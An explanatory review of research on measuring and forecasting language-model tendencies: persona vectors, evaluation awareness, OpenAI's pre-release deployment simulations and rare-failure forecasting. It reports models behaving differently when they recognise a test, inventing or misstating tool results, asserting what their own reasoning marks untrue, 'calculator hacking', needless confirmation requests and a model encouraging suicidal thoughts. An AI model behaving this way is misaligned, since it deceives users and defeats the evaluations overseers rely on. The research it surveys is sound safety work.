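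These predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen question that the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. For models instructed to be neutral, the average score was 0.673 with ratings of abilities alone and 0.689 when the rating for ultracrepidarianism was added. The gains were similar for models that had been pushed towards or away from the tendency.

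The researchers repeated the comparison on six existing sets of questions, including law-school and civil-service exams, that were not designed to test tendencies. When the program had to predict results on a set it had not seen in training, ratings of tendencies added 0.019 on average, and ten of the twelve models showed a gain. When it had seen other questions from the same set, the ratings added 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ratings therefore helped most with unfamiliar tasks, where forecasters most need help, though the gain there was still small.

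Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that propensities estimated on one set of questions predict behaviour on others, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. The extra information the program received was about the *questions*, and the program learned about each model from that model's results on other exam questions. This shows that a model gets some questions wrong because of the tendencies they require. It is only indirect evidence that a value of θ estimated from the artificial questions holds for an exam. A direct test would use that value in the formula to calculate the probability of success on each exam question, then compare the predictions with the results.

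### A battery of 28 tendencies

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies, including altruism, conformity, need for power and impatience for rewards. They released written scales for all of them, along with 8,376 questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions and recorded an intended band for each. GPT-5.1, a later model, then assigned each question a band without seeing the intended one.

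The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and for 83.2% their lower and upper ends each differed by at most one level. Exact agreement ranged from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy. Since both models worked from the same written scales, their agreement shows that the scales are fairly clear, but not that a system with a high score for conformity, for example, will conform when it does real work. Romero and colleagues did not estimate any system's tendencies, and they leave agents and stability over a long conversation to later research.

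Every intended band extends to at least one end of the scale. Each question tests for either too much of a tendency or too little, so a tester needs both kinds to locate a system near the middle.

### Directions inside the model

A θ of 1 summarises a model's answers but does not show what in the model produces them. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues looked for the causal basis of traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues describe this four-step method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

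1. Give a model two opposite instructions, one that calls for the trait and one that discourages it, and have it answer the same questions under each.
2. Have a second model score the answers, and keep only those that clearly show the trait or clearly lack it.
3. At one layer of the network, average the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, over the answers in each group.
4. Subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity, and this is the persona vector.

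Researchers can then *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activity while it writes. If this strengthens the trait in answers to new questions, the direction can help cause the behaviour. Developers can also use the vectors to predict behaviour before it happens. They can watch for movement along a direction while they train a model, and filter out training data that would push the model towards a harmful trait.

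Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four such directions through the training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of the initial training. These early vectors still steered the finished model, although their similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical. A later stage of training, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, made the model harder to steer towards evil or sycophancy but did not remove the directions.

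Steering can change decisions as well as phrasing. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model play the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Its reasons also changed, and the word "utility", which appeared about once in five replies without steering, almost disappeared. Sun and Zhang did not use the game to build the vector, so this is evidence that the vector captures something broader than a way of answering the questions used to build it.

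### Whether a direction makes the explanation less empty

This work partly answers the earlier objection that citing a trait only renames the behaviour. If a vector changes how much money a model gives away, or still works after further training, it supports predictions that could have turned out false.

However, steering shows what *can* produce a behaviour, which may differ from what produced it in an ordinary reply. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, scored 53 traits in two open models on a scale from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models did not express strongly by default, including exaggeration, making things up and sycophancy. So a developer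 who can steer a model into flattery has not shown that it tends to flatter. To explain a particular flattering reply, she would need to find that the model's internal activity was already far along the steering direction when it produced the reply, and that reducing this made flattery less likely.

Reducing a trait is harder than adding one. When Sun and Zhang steered their model away from altruism, it became only slightly more selfish, and with stronger steering it offered *more* money in two of the games. They suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that directions for the main human personality traits are better for detecting a trait than for changing it, and that these directions are not independent of one another. According to *VSPO* (2026),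 the effect of steering depends heavily on the layer, the strength and the method used to construct the vector. Zeng and colleagues steered one model along two directions at once and found that some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other.

Failing to find a direction for a trait is also only weak evidence that the trait is absent. Zeng and colleagues could not at first build a vector for evil answers in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write them even when instructed to. They then built one from a specially retrained version of the model, and applying it to the original produced evil answers. Some refusals remained, and these appeared in the model's written reasoning. This looks like masking, with the training against evil answers acting like the packing around the glass cup.

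Developers can use the formula with bands to predict how often a model will succeed, but not to work out how to change that rate, except by rewriting the model's instructions. They can use a persona vector to change a trait, but the vector alone isn't enough to predict how often the trait will appear when nobody is steering the model.

### What models say about themselves

An easier way to measure a tendency is to ask the model about it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models two questionnaires that psychologists use for people, one on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-control. They then tested the models' behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose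 them. In another, it judges a moral dilemma and then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

Only about 24% of the links between a self-described trait and behaviour were statistically significant. If the self-descriptions were unrelated to behaviour, we would expect about 5% to be significant by chance, so they may carry some information. But 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who interprets the self-descriptions as she would a person's answers will therefore be wrong about as often as right.

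The design of Han and colleagues' study probably weakened some of these links. For each model, they compared differences in its self-descriptions across prompts, temperatures and repetitions with differences in its behaviour. A trained model describes itself in much the same way each time, so there were few differences in self-description to compare.

Their other experiment avoids this problem because it changes the self-descriptions a great deal. Instructing models to be agreeable raised their questionnaire scores so much that one could identify the instructed models from the scores alone, but how readily the models gave in to a user's opinion was almost no help in identifying them. Similarly, an instruction to be self-controlled raised self-control scores but did not reliably change how many cards the models turned over.

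This seems to conflict with the finding that instructions shift a model's choices between gambles. The results may differ because Romero-Alvarado and colleagues told models to seek or avoid risk and then tested exactly that, while Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable and then tested for sycophancy, which goes with agreeableness in people. A trait word like "agreeable" stands for a group of dispositions that people tend to have together. If these dispositions don't occur together in models, explaining that a model gave in because it is agreeable will lead to wrong predictions, even if the model consistently describes itself as agreeable.

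Larger models did somewhat better. In Qwen3-235B, 82% of the links had the same direction as in humans, and this was the only model whose result was clearly better than chance. The study left out models that write long reasoning before they answer.

A model's statements can even shift in the opposite direction from its behaviour. Sun and Zhang built a vector for forgiveness and tested it in a game in which the model decides how much money to entrust to a player who has betrayed it before. As they increased the steering, a second model rated the replies as more forgiving, but the steered model's decisions became less forgiving. It wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious sum of around $30. Much of the research on persona vectors measures tendencies by having a second model read the replies, which risks measuring tone rather than behaviour.

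### Recognising a test

Tests can also mismeasure a stable tendency if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the support agent wrongly denies 1% of claims when it thinks the conversation is a test and 5% otherwise. If it recognises 60% of test conversations and never mistakes a real customer for a test, the tester will measure a rate of 2.6%. The rate for real customers will be 5%, almost twice as high, although the agent's dispositions have not changed.

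Models seem to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair set the same task, once as a real user's request and once as part of a test. They used the probe to separate real conversations from questions in an honesty test. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, though at some layers it did worse than chance. The honesty questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style. Heidari and colleagues think their matched pairs make it unlikely that the probe relied on these differences, but they mention another study's warning that a prompt's format can distort such probes' results.

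For every model, a second model found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of responses to the honesty questions. The responses that did show signs were hardly more likely to come from prompts that the probe classed as tests. In four of the six models, these signs were no more strongly linked to the probe's direction than to a random one. A developer who finds no remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning therefore cannot conclude that the model treats the test as real use.

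Steering along the probe's direction increased such remarks by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale in most of the models that the researchers steered. They did not measure whether steering made the models more honest, so this experiment does not show whether recognising a test changes conduct.

The evidence on conduct conflicts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a summary of it:

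- Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that changing a model's internal signal for a test shifts behaviour that matters for safety, but the size and even the direction of the shift vary between models.
- Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed reasoning about being tested, and this changed how often models acted covertly.
- Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention a test often behave more safely.
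- Knecht and colleagues (2026) also added or removed such remarks, in open-weight reasoning models, and found small effects on the answers at most.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) also cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who tested whether 25 models comply with requests at different rates when they believe someone is observing them. The rates differed by more than 1% in only five models.

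Aranguri and Bloom found a correlation, which could have a common cause. A contrived scenario might lead a model both to remark on the test and to act cautiously, even if the remark has no effect. Adding or removing the remark avoids this problem, but models tend to ignore inserted sentences that do not fit, as the blackmail experiments showed, so a small effect may partly reflect the method. The studies also measured different things, since a model that suspects a test might act covertly less often and still give the same answers to ordinary questions. On this evidence, recognising a test changes what some models do in some tests that bear on safety. The evidence does not justify assuming a large effect everywhere or ruling one out for a model that nobody has checked.

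Researchers can improve the measurements by creating a model whose behaviour reveals what situation it thinks it is in. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (short notes about kinds of data) to its code during evaluations but not in deployment. When the hints appear, a tester knows that the model is treating the task as a test, even if the model doesn't write that it is. Steering the model towards treating the task as deployment reduced the hints. Because the researchers built in the link between recognition and behaviour, the model is useful for checking methods but provides little evidence of how common such links are.

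Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model's output referred so often to being tested that the results were unreliable.

### Where tendencies have held steady

The most consistent tendencies in these experiments are the ones that developers train for. Zeng and colleagues tested nine traits that matter for an agent's work, such as being resourceful, collaborative and focused on a goal, and both of their models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, showed all nine without steering. Of 17 traits that a therapist might have, both models naturally showed the same six, including empathy and trustworthiness, and a psychologist who had not seen the results judged all six desirable. The models differed much more in general personality, with Qwen3-8B naturally showing three of 19 traits and gpt-oss-20b showing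 seven. A tester can therefore expect a new assistant to be cooperative and focused on its task, but has to measure traits such as humour and pessimism in each model.

These results come from single replies to short questions, and longer conversations can move a model away from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the internal activity for each role. The main difference between the roles was how closely they resembled the models' default character, the helpful assistant. How far a model moved from that default during a conversation predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour. Coding and other bounded tasks kept the models close to the default, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature often moved them away. In one simulated conversation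 with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging thoughts of suicide. Keeping the models' activity within its normal range reduced such behaviour without making them less capable.

This is a good example of a disposition that depends on triggering conditions. The description "the model is supportive" reliably predicts how a support agent will treat a customer with a broken kettle, but is less reliable for a customer who has spent an hour describing her despair. A test made up of short conversations about refunds would never include the conditions under which the agent's behaviour changes.

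Most of these experiments used open models, multiple-choice questions, games or simulated users, and many relied on a second model to judge the results. They rarely tracked a tendency over dozens of steps in which an agent uses tools and its earlier actions change what it faces next. None of them used a rate measured in the laboratory to predict the rate among real customers and then measured the actual rate.

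## Forecasts of deployed behaviour checked against what happened

A developer can test whether a measured tendency carries over to real users by writing down a forecast before releasing a model and counting cases of the behaviour afterwards. The forecast has to be about rates, because nobody knows in advance which messages customers will write, and few people could work out the random draws even if they had the messages.

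### The arithmetic of rates

Suppose the support agent insults the customer in one of every 10,000 conversations. In 100,000 independent conversations we should expect 10 insults, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 3.2. The count will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. In a million conversations the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, so the typical error shrinks from about a third of the expected count to a tenth. The larger sample doesn't make it any easier to predict which customers will be insulted.

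Rarer behaviour is harder to measure. If the true rate is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 0.1% chance of producing a case, since 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.001. A million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Finding no cases in 1,000 queries is therefore weak evidence of safety. A test of that size would miss even a behaviour with a rate of 0.3% about one time in twenty.

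These figures assume that the conversations are independent. Often they aren't, and a tester who assumes they are can be far too sure of her forecast. A fault in the order database affects every customer who writes that afternoon, and people copy provocative messages from one another. Suppose this copying makes the insults come in bursts of ten. The expected total in 100,000 conversations is still 10, but the standard deviation rises to about 10, and the chance of seeing no insults rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 37%.

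### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The most detailed comparison of forecasts with real use comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a five-step method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. Take a uniform sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it.
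2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have another model, the grader, label each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it labels is the forecast.
5. After release, have the same grader label the new model's replies to real users, and compare.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The study excluded business customers, other companies' applications, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results describe only part of the traffic.

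Because the simulated conversations have real openings, the method also largely avoids models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post accompanying the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7. The rates Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4 give almost the same median, 1.47. The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation did better than repeating the old rate in the first four categories and worse in the last four.

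| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
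| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results is impressive because the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted the new level to within 5%. Some of the smaller errors elsewhere may be due to chance. A behaviour with a true rate of 5 in 100,000 will appear ten times on average in 200,000 replies, but could easily appear seven or thirteen times.

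A typical error of 1.5 is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates (on a logarithmic scale) over three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some categories are many times as common as others in release after release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the listed rates give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

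Williams and colleagues chose the comparison with the old rates as their main test before seeing the results, and they report that the simulation did not pass it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depends on the probability each forecast gave the actual count, so common behaviours affect it most. The good forecast about tool results and the bad one about untrue facts almost cancelled out, so the error about the browser was enough to make the simulation's average score worse than that of the old rates.

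The method did better when behaviour changed. In eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was a better predictor than the old rate. It also predicted the direction of large changes better than an existing OpenAI test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers only prohibited content. Of 13 large changes in such content over three releases, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the existing test in seven (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no cases for any model and so predicted no change. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the existing test seven times.

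The direction of a change is easier to predict partly because it comes from comparing two simulations, so an error common to both cancels out. For example, the simulated rate of harassment by GPT-5.2 was 37.6 in 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0, and the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was similarly low.

These results would help a developer decide where to look before a release, though she could not know in advance which behaviours would change a lot. If she used the simulated rates for every behaviour, her forecasts would be about as accurate on average as if she had assumed no change.

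### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions on the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. The model and the mix of conversations are then the same as on the real service, so any gap between the result and the real rate must come from the simulation or from chance. If the result differs from the original forecast, the change in conversations is the likely cause.

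Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not perfectly reproduce the real service. If it had, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The worst forecast, for using the browser as a calculator, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software on the live service, which they say they have since fixed.

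That behaviour, which the researchers call *calculator hacking*, also provides the only test of whether the audit can find something new. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later ran it on a simulation of that model's release. OpenAI writes at one point that the method surfaced calculator hacking before release, but the audit was retrospective, so it can show at most that the method would have done so. Finding one fairly common behaviour is also little evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

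The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate above about 0.003%, and an audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in a sample that size, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is only about 0.5%. Concluding that the prediction held still assumes that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

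### Simulated tools and public conversations

An agent's work is harder to replay because its next step depends on files, databases and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent, Codex.

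The model that imitated the tools did so more realistically when it had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a store of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, another model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and judged which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. Both the imitator and the judge were based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might detect flaws that this one missed.

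Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the originals. OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margin of error. The researchers also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but did not publish a later count to compare with them.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. When they used 100,000 of these conversations as openings, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.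 An outside auditor could therefore roughly tell which problems are common, but would often be wrong about whether a new release had made one of them worse.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to test for

OpenAI estimates that the simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

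Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from tests that contain none. They first give each query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the failure, rather than a yes-or-no result. For example, the support agent might answer a message politely in a test but reply to the same message with an insult in one sample out of 5,000. A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many replies to the query. If the failure is an exact piece of text, she can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives each token.

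Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that these highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest query reaches 10⁻⁴. Going from the one-in-100 level to the one-in-1,000 level has halved the exponent from −8 to −4. If each further tenfold step halves it again, the riskiest of 10,000 queries should reach about 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. The tester would then be predicting a query that elicits the behaviour about one time in ten, although no query in her test did so more than one time in 10,000.

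This regularity is a *power law*: the negative logarithm of the highest probability is proportional to the number of queries raised to a fixed power. To use it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n should exceed, which is −(log n + b)/a.

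Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)), where μ and β set the distribution's position and spread. For large x this is very nearly e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in x. The theory doesn't establish that language models belong to the Gumbel case. Jones and colleagues support that choice with an analogy to the way a model's errors shrink during training, and with the fit to their data.

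Their main experiment used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and 10,000 to 500,000 as the "deployment". They reused queries to reach the largest sizes. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

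| Forecast quantity | Straight-line method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. That is small relative to the range of the true values, which spanned tens of powers of ten, and 72% of these forecasts came within one power of ten. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is, and the straight-line method was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

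Most of these figures concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would elicit that information more than half the time.

The experiment involved no real users, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. It therefore shows that the method works on many more queries, but doesn't show whether it works on queries of a different kind.

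### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on messages written by real people, taken from WildChat and marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights, the forecast for the worst message was too low. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 messages to make a forecast for 2,050 others, and it was too low by a factor of about 60.

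They explain such failures by splitting the error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ T + C − G

T is noise from having only a few high scores to fit, and it tends to make the forecast too high. C appears when the true pattern is curved. If scores rise faster than the line among rarer queries, C is negative and the forecast is too low. G appears when the deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test missed. Suppose 0.3% of the support agent's customers know a trick phrase that makes it abusive. A test of 44 messages will probably include none from these customers, while a deployment of 900 messages will very probably include at least one. The highest scores in the test then can't be used to predict the highest scores in use, and fitting the line better would not help.

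Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to retrain the model until the line fits. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60. They needed a safeguard because, in a version without one, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

Other researchers have worked on measuring small probabilities with less computation, which would give the method better inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that a single run can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. They gave models 313 harmful requests without trying to get round the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always took the most probable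 token, but it complied with 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

To estimate the probability of rare harmful replies with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues steer a copy of the model towards harmful replies and correct for the steering afterwards. If the steered copy is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a case. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no case. They also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. They could still use estimates from one set of requests to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another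 estimator and likewise suggests using such estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

### Scoring the forecaster

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), a proposal by Alan Chan published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, would score developers on how well they predict their own models' behaviour, whereas the work above scores prediction methods. For example, a developer might submit a model to a regulator along with its test results. The regulator would then design further tests, describe them to the developer and ask it to predict, without running them, whether the model will succeed at each one. If the predictions are little better than chance, the developer probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations, and the regulator might ask for more testing or restrict the release.

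Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, but he warns that if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily, developers will learn to overestimate everything. He suggests grading the reasoning as well as the prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate. He is unsure whether the exercise is worthwhile, since developers could run more tests instead, and it may be that nobody predicts well.

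OpenAI's comparison with the old rates resembles Chan's comparison with a poorly informed group, and by that standard the simulation did not clearly do better. But Chan would stop the developer from running the model on the test cases, so a good score would require understanding the model. Williams and colleagues ran the new model on many realistic cases and counted the results, which requires a good sample but very little insight into why the model behaves as it does.

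### What a correct forecast depends on

The forecast of about 198 misreported tool results per 100,000 replies needed a sample of conversations like the ones to come, a simulation that worked like the real service, and a grader that applied the same standard to simulated and real replies. It did not need each misreport to be determined by its causes, and would have been just as good if the servers had taken their random numbers from radioactive decay. The forecast for calculator hacking probably failed because the simulation used different software, and knowing that every output had a sufficient cause would not have corrected it.

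Replaying conversations also gives some support to explaining behaviour by a model's dispositions. If two models reply to the same openings under the same conditions and one invents tool results three times as often, the difference cannot come from the users. But predicting a rate correctly does not identify the cause of the behaviour. The old rates, for example, predicted most categories well without any theory of why models misbehave.

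The most obvious thing that can change is how people use a model. Changes in conversations between successive GPT-5 models caused only modest forecasting errors, but these were similar products a few months apart. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category varied more during one model's time in service than between models, although changes to the model's instructions caused some of that variation. Forecasts of rare failures are more vulnerable to changes in use. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sets of queries can be almost identical overall while their riskiest queries differ by any amount. When they used mild attempts to extract the password to forecast the results of more aggressive ones, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

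New tools cause a different problem, because old conversations contain no requests that rely on them. Nobody could have found calculator hacking by replaying conversations in which the model had no browser. Williams and colleagues accept that their results are no evidence that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

A rate per reply can also be misleading for long agent runs. If an agent does something damaging in one of every 100,000 replies and a project takes 200 replies, about one project in 500 will include some damage. This estimate assumes that replies are independent, but an agent that has made one mistake may build on it. The published simulations regenerate a single reply, which for a coding agent may include many tool calls. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns of conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

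The last difficulty is that OpenAI made the forecasts, ran the grader and holds the logs. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all insults both times, the forecast will match the count, but both will be half the true rate.

OpenAI filed its forecasts on a public register. The forecasts it filed on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, did not significantly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the existing test (p = 0.13). After the release, the team improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. These clearly beat the existing test (p = 0.006). The team then found two errors in its figures, both favouring the simulation. Correcting them raised the p-value to 0.047, and Williams and colleagues say that readers should no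 longer treat the result as confirming their prediction. Outsiders can follow these changes in the published record, but only someone with access to the conversations could check the counts.

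## Investigations of deployed systems after unexpected behaviour

Nobody can predict every behaviour. When a system does something unexpected, its developer has to work back from the behaviour to its causes, often using logs that engineers set up for other purposes. OpenAI investigated a strange habit of speech this way, and Anthropic investigated a drop in quality. OpenAI and METR, an outside research organisation, used the same approach to investigate an attack by AI agents on another company.

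### A habit of mentioning goblins

In November 2025, users complained that OpenAI's newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company checked the model for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors and did little harm. OpenAI found the first clue to their origin only after GPT-5.4 had produced many more of them.

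ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions to their conversations. The "Nerdy" personality told the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. To compare the rates, we divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the replies:

Nerdy replies: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other replies: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342

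Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other replies. OpenAI reasoned that if goblins had become fashionable on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities. That is a fair argument, but users chose their own personalities, and people who choose "Nerdy" may ask more questions about fantasy games. The difference could reflect the Nerdy instructions, the interests of the people who chose them, or something the model had learned.

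Changes over time help to separate these. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports how much goblin mentions grew between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality.

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | GPT-5.4 as a multiple of GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

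If the Nerdy instructions stayed the same, they cannot by themselves explain a fortyfold rise. Nerdy users are also unlikely to have become forty times as interested in goblins between two releases. If the factor of 78 describes GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions in all other replies grew as they did in the default personality, then Nerdy replies from GPT-5.2 would have mentioned goblins only about 78 × 1.64 / 39.8 = 3.2 times as often as other replies. On this rough estimate, the instructions and the users' interests together explain a factor of about three, and the rest of the difference appeared with the newer model.

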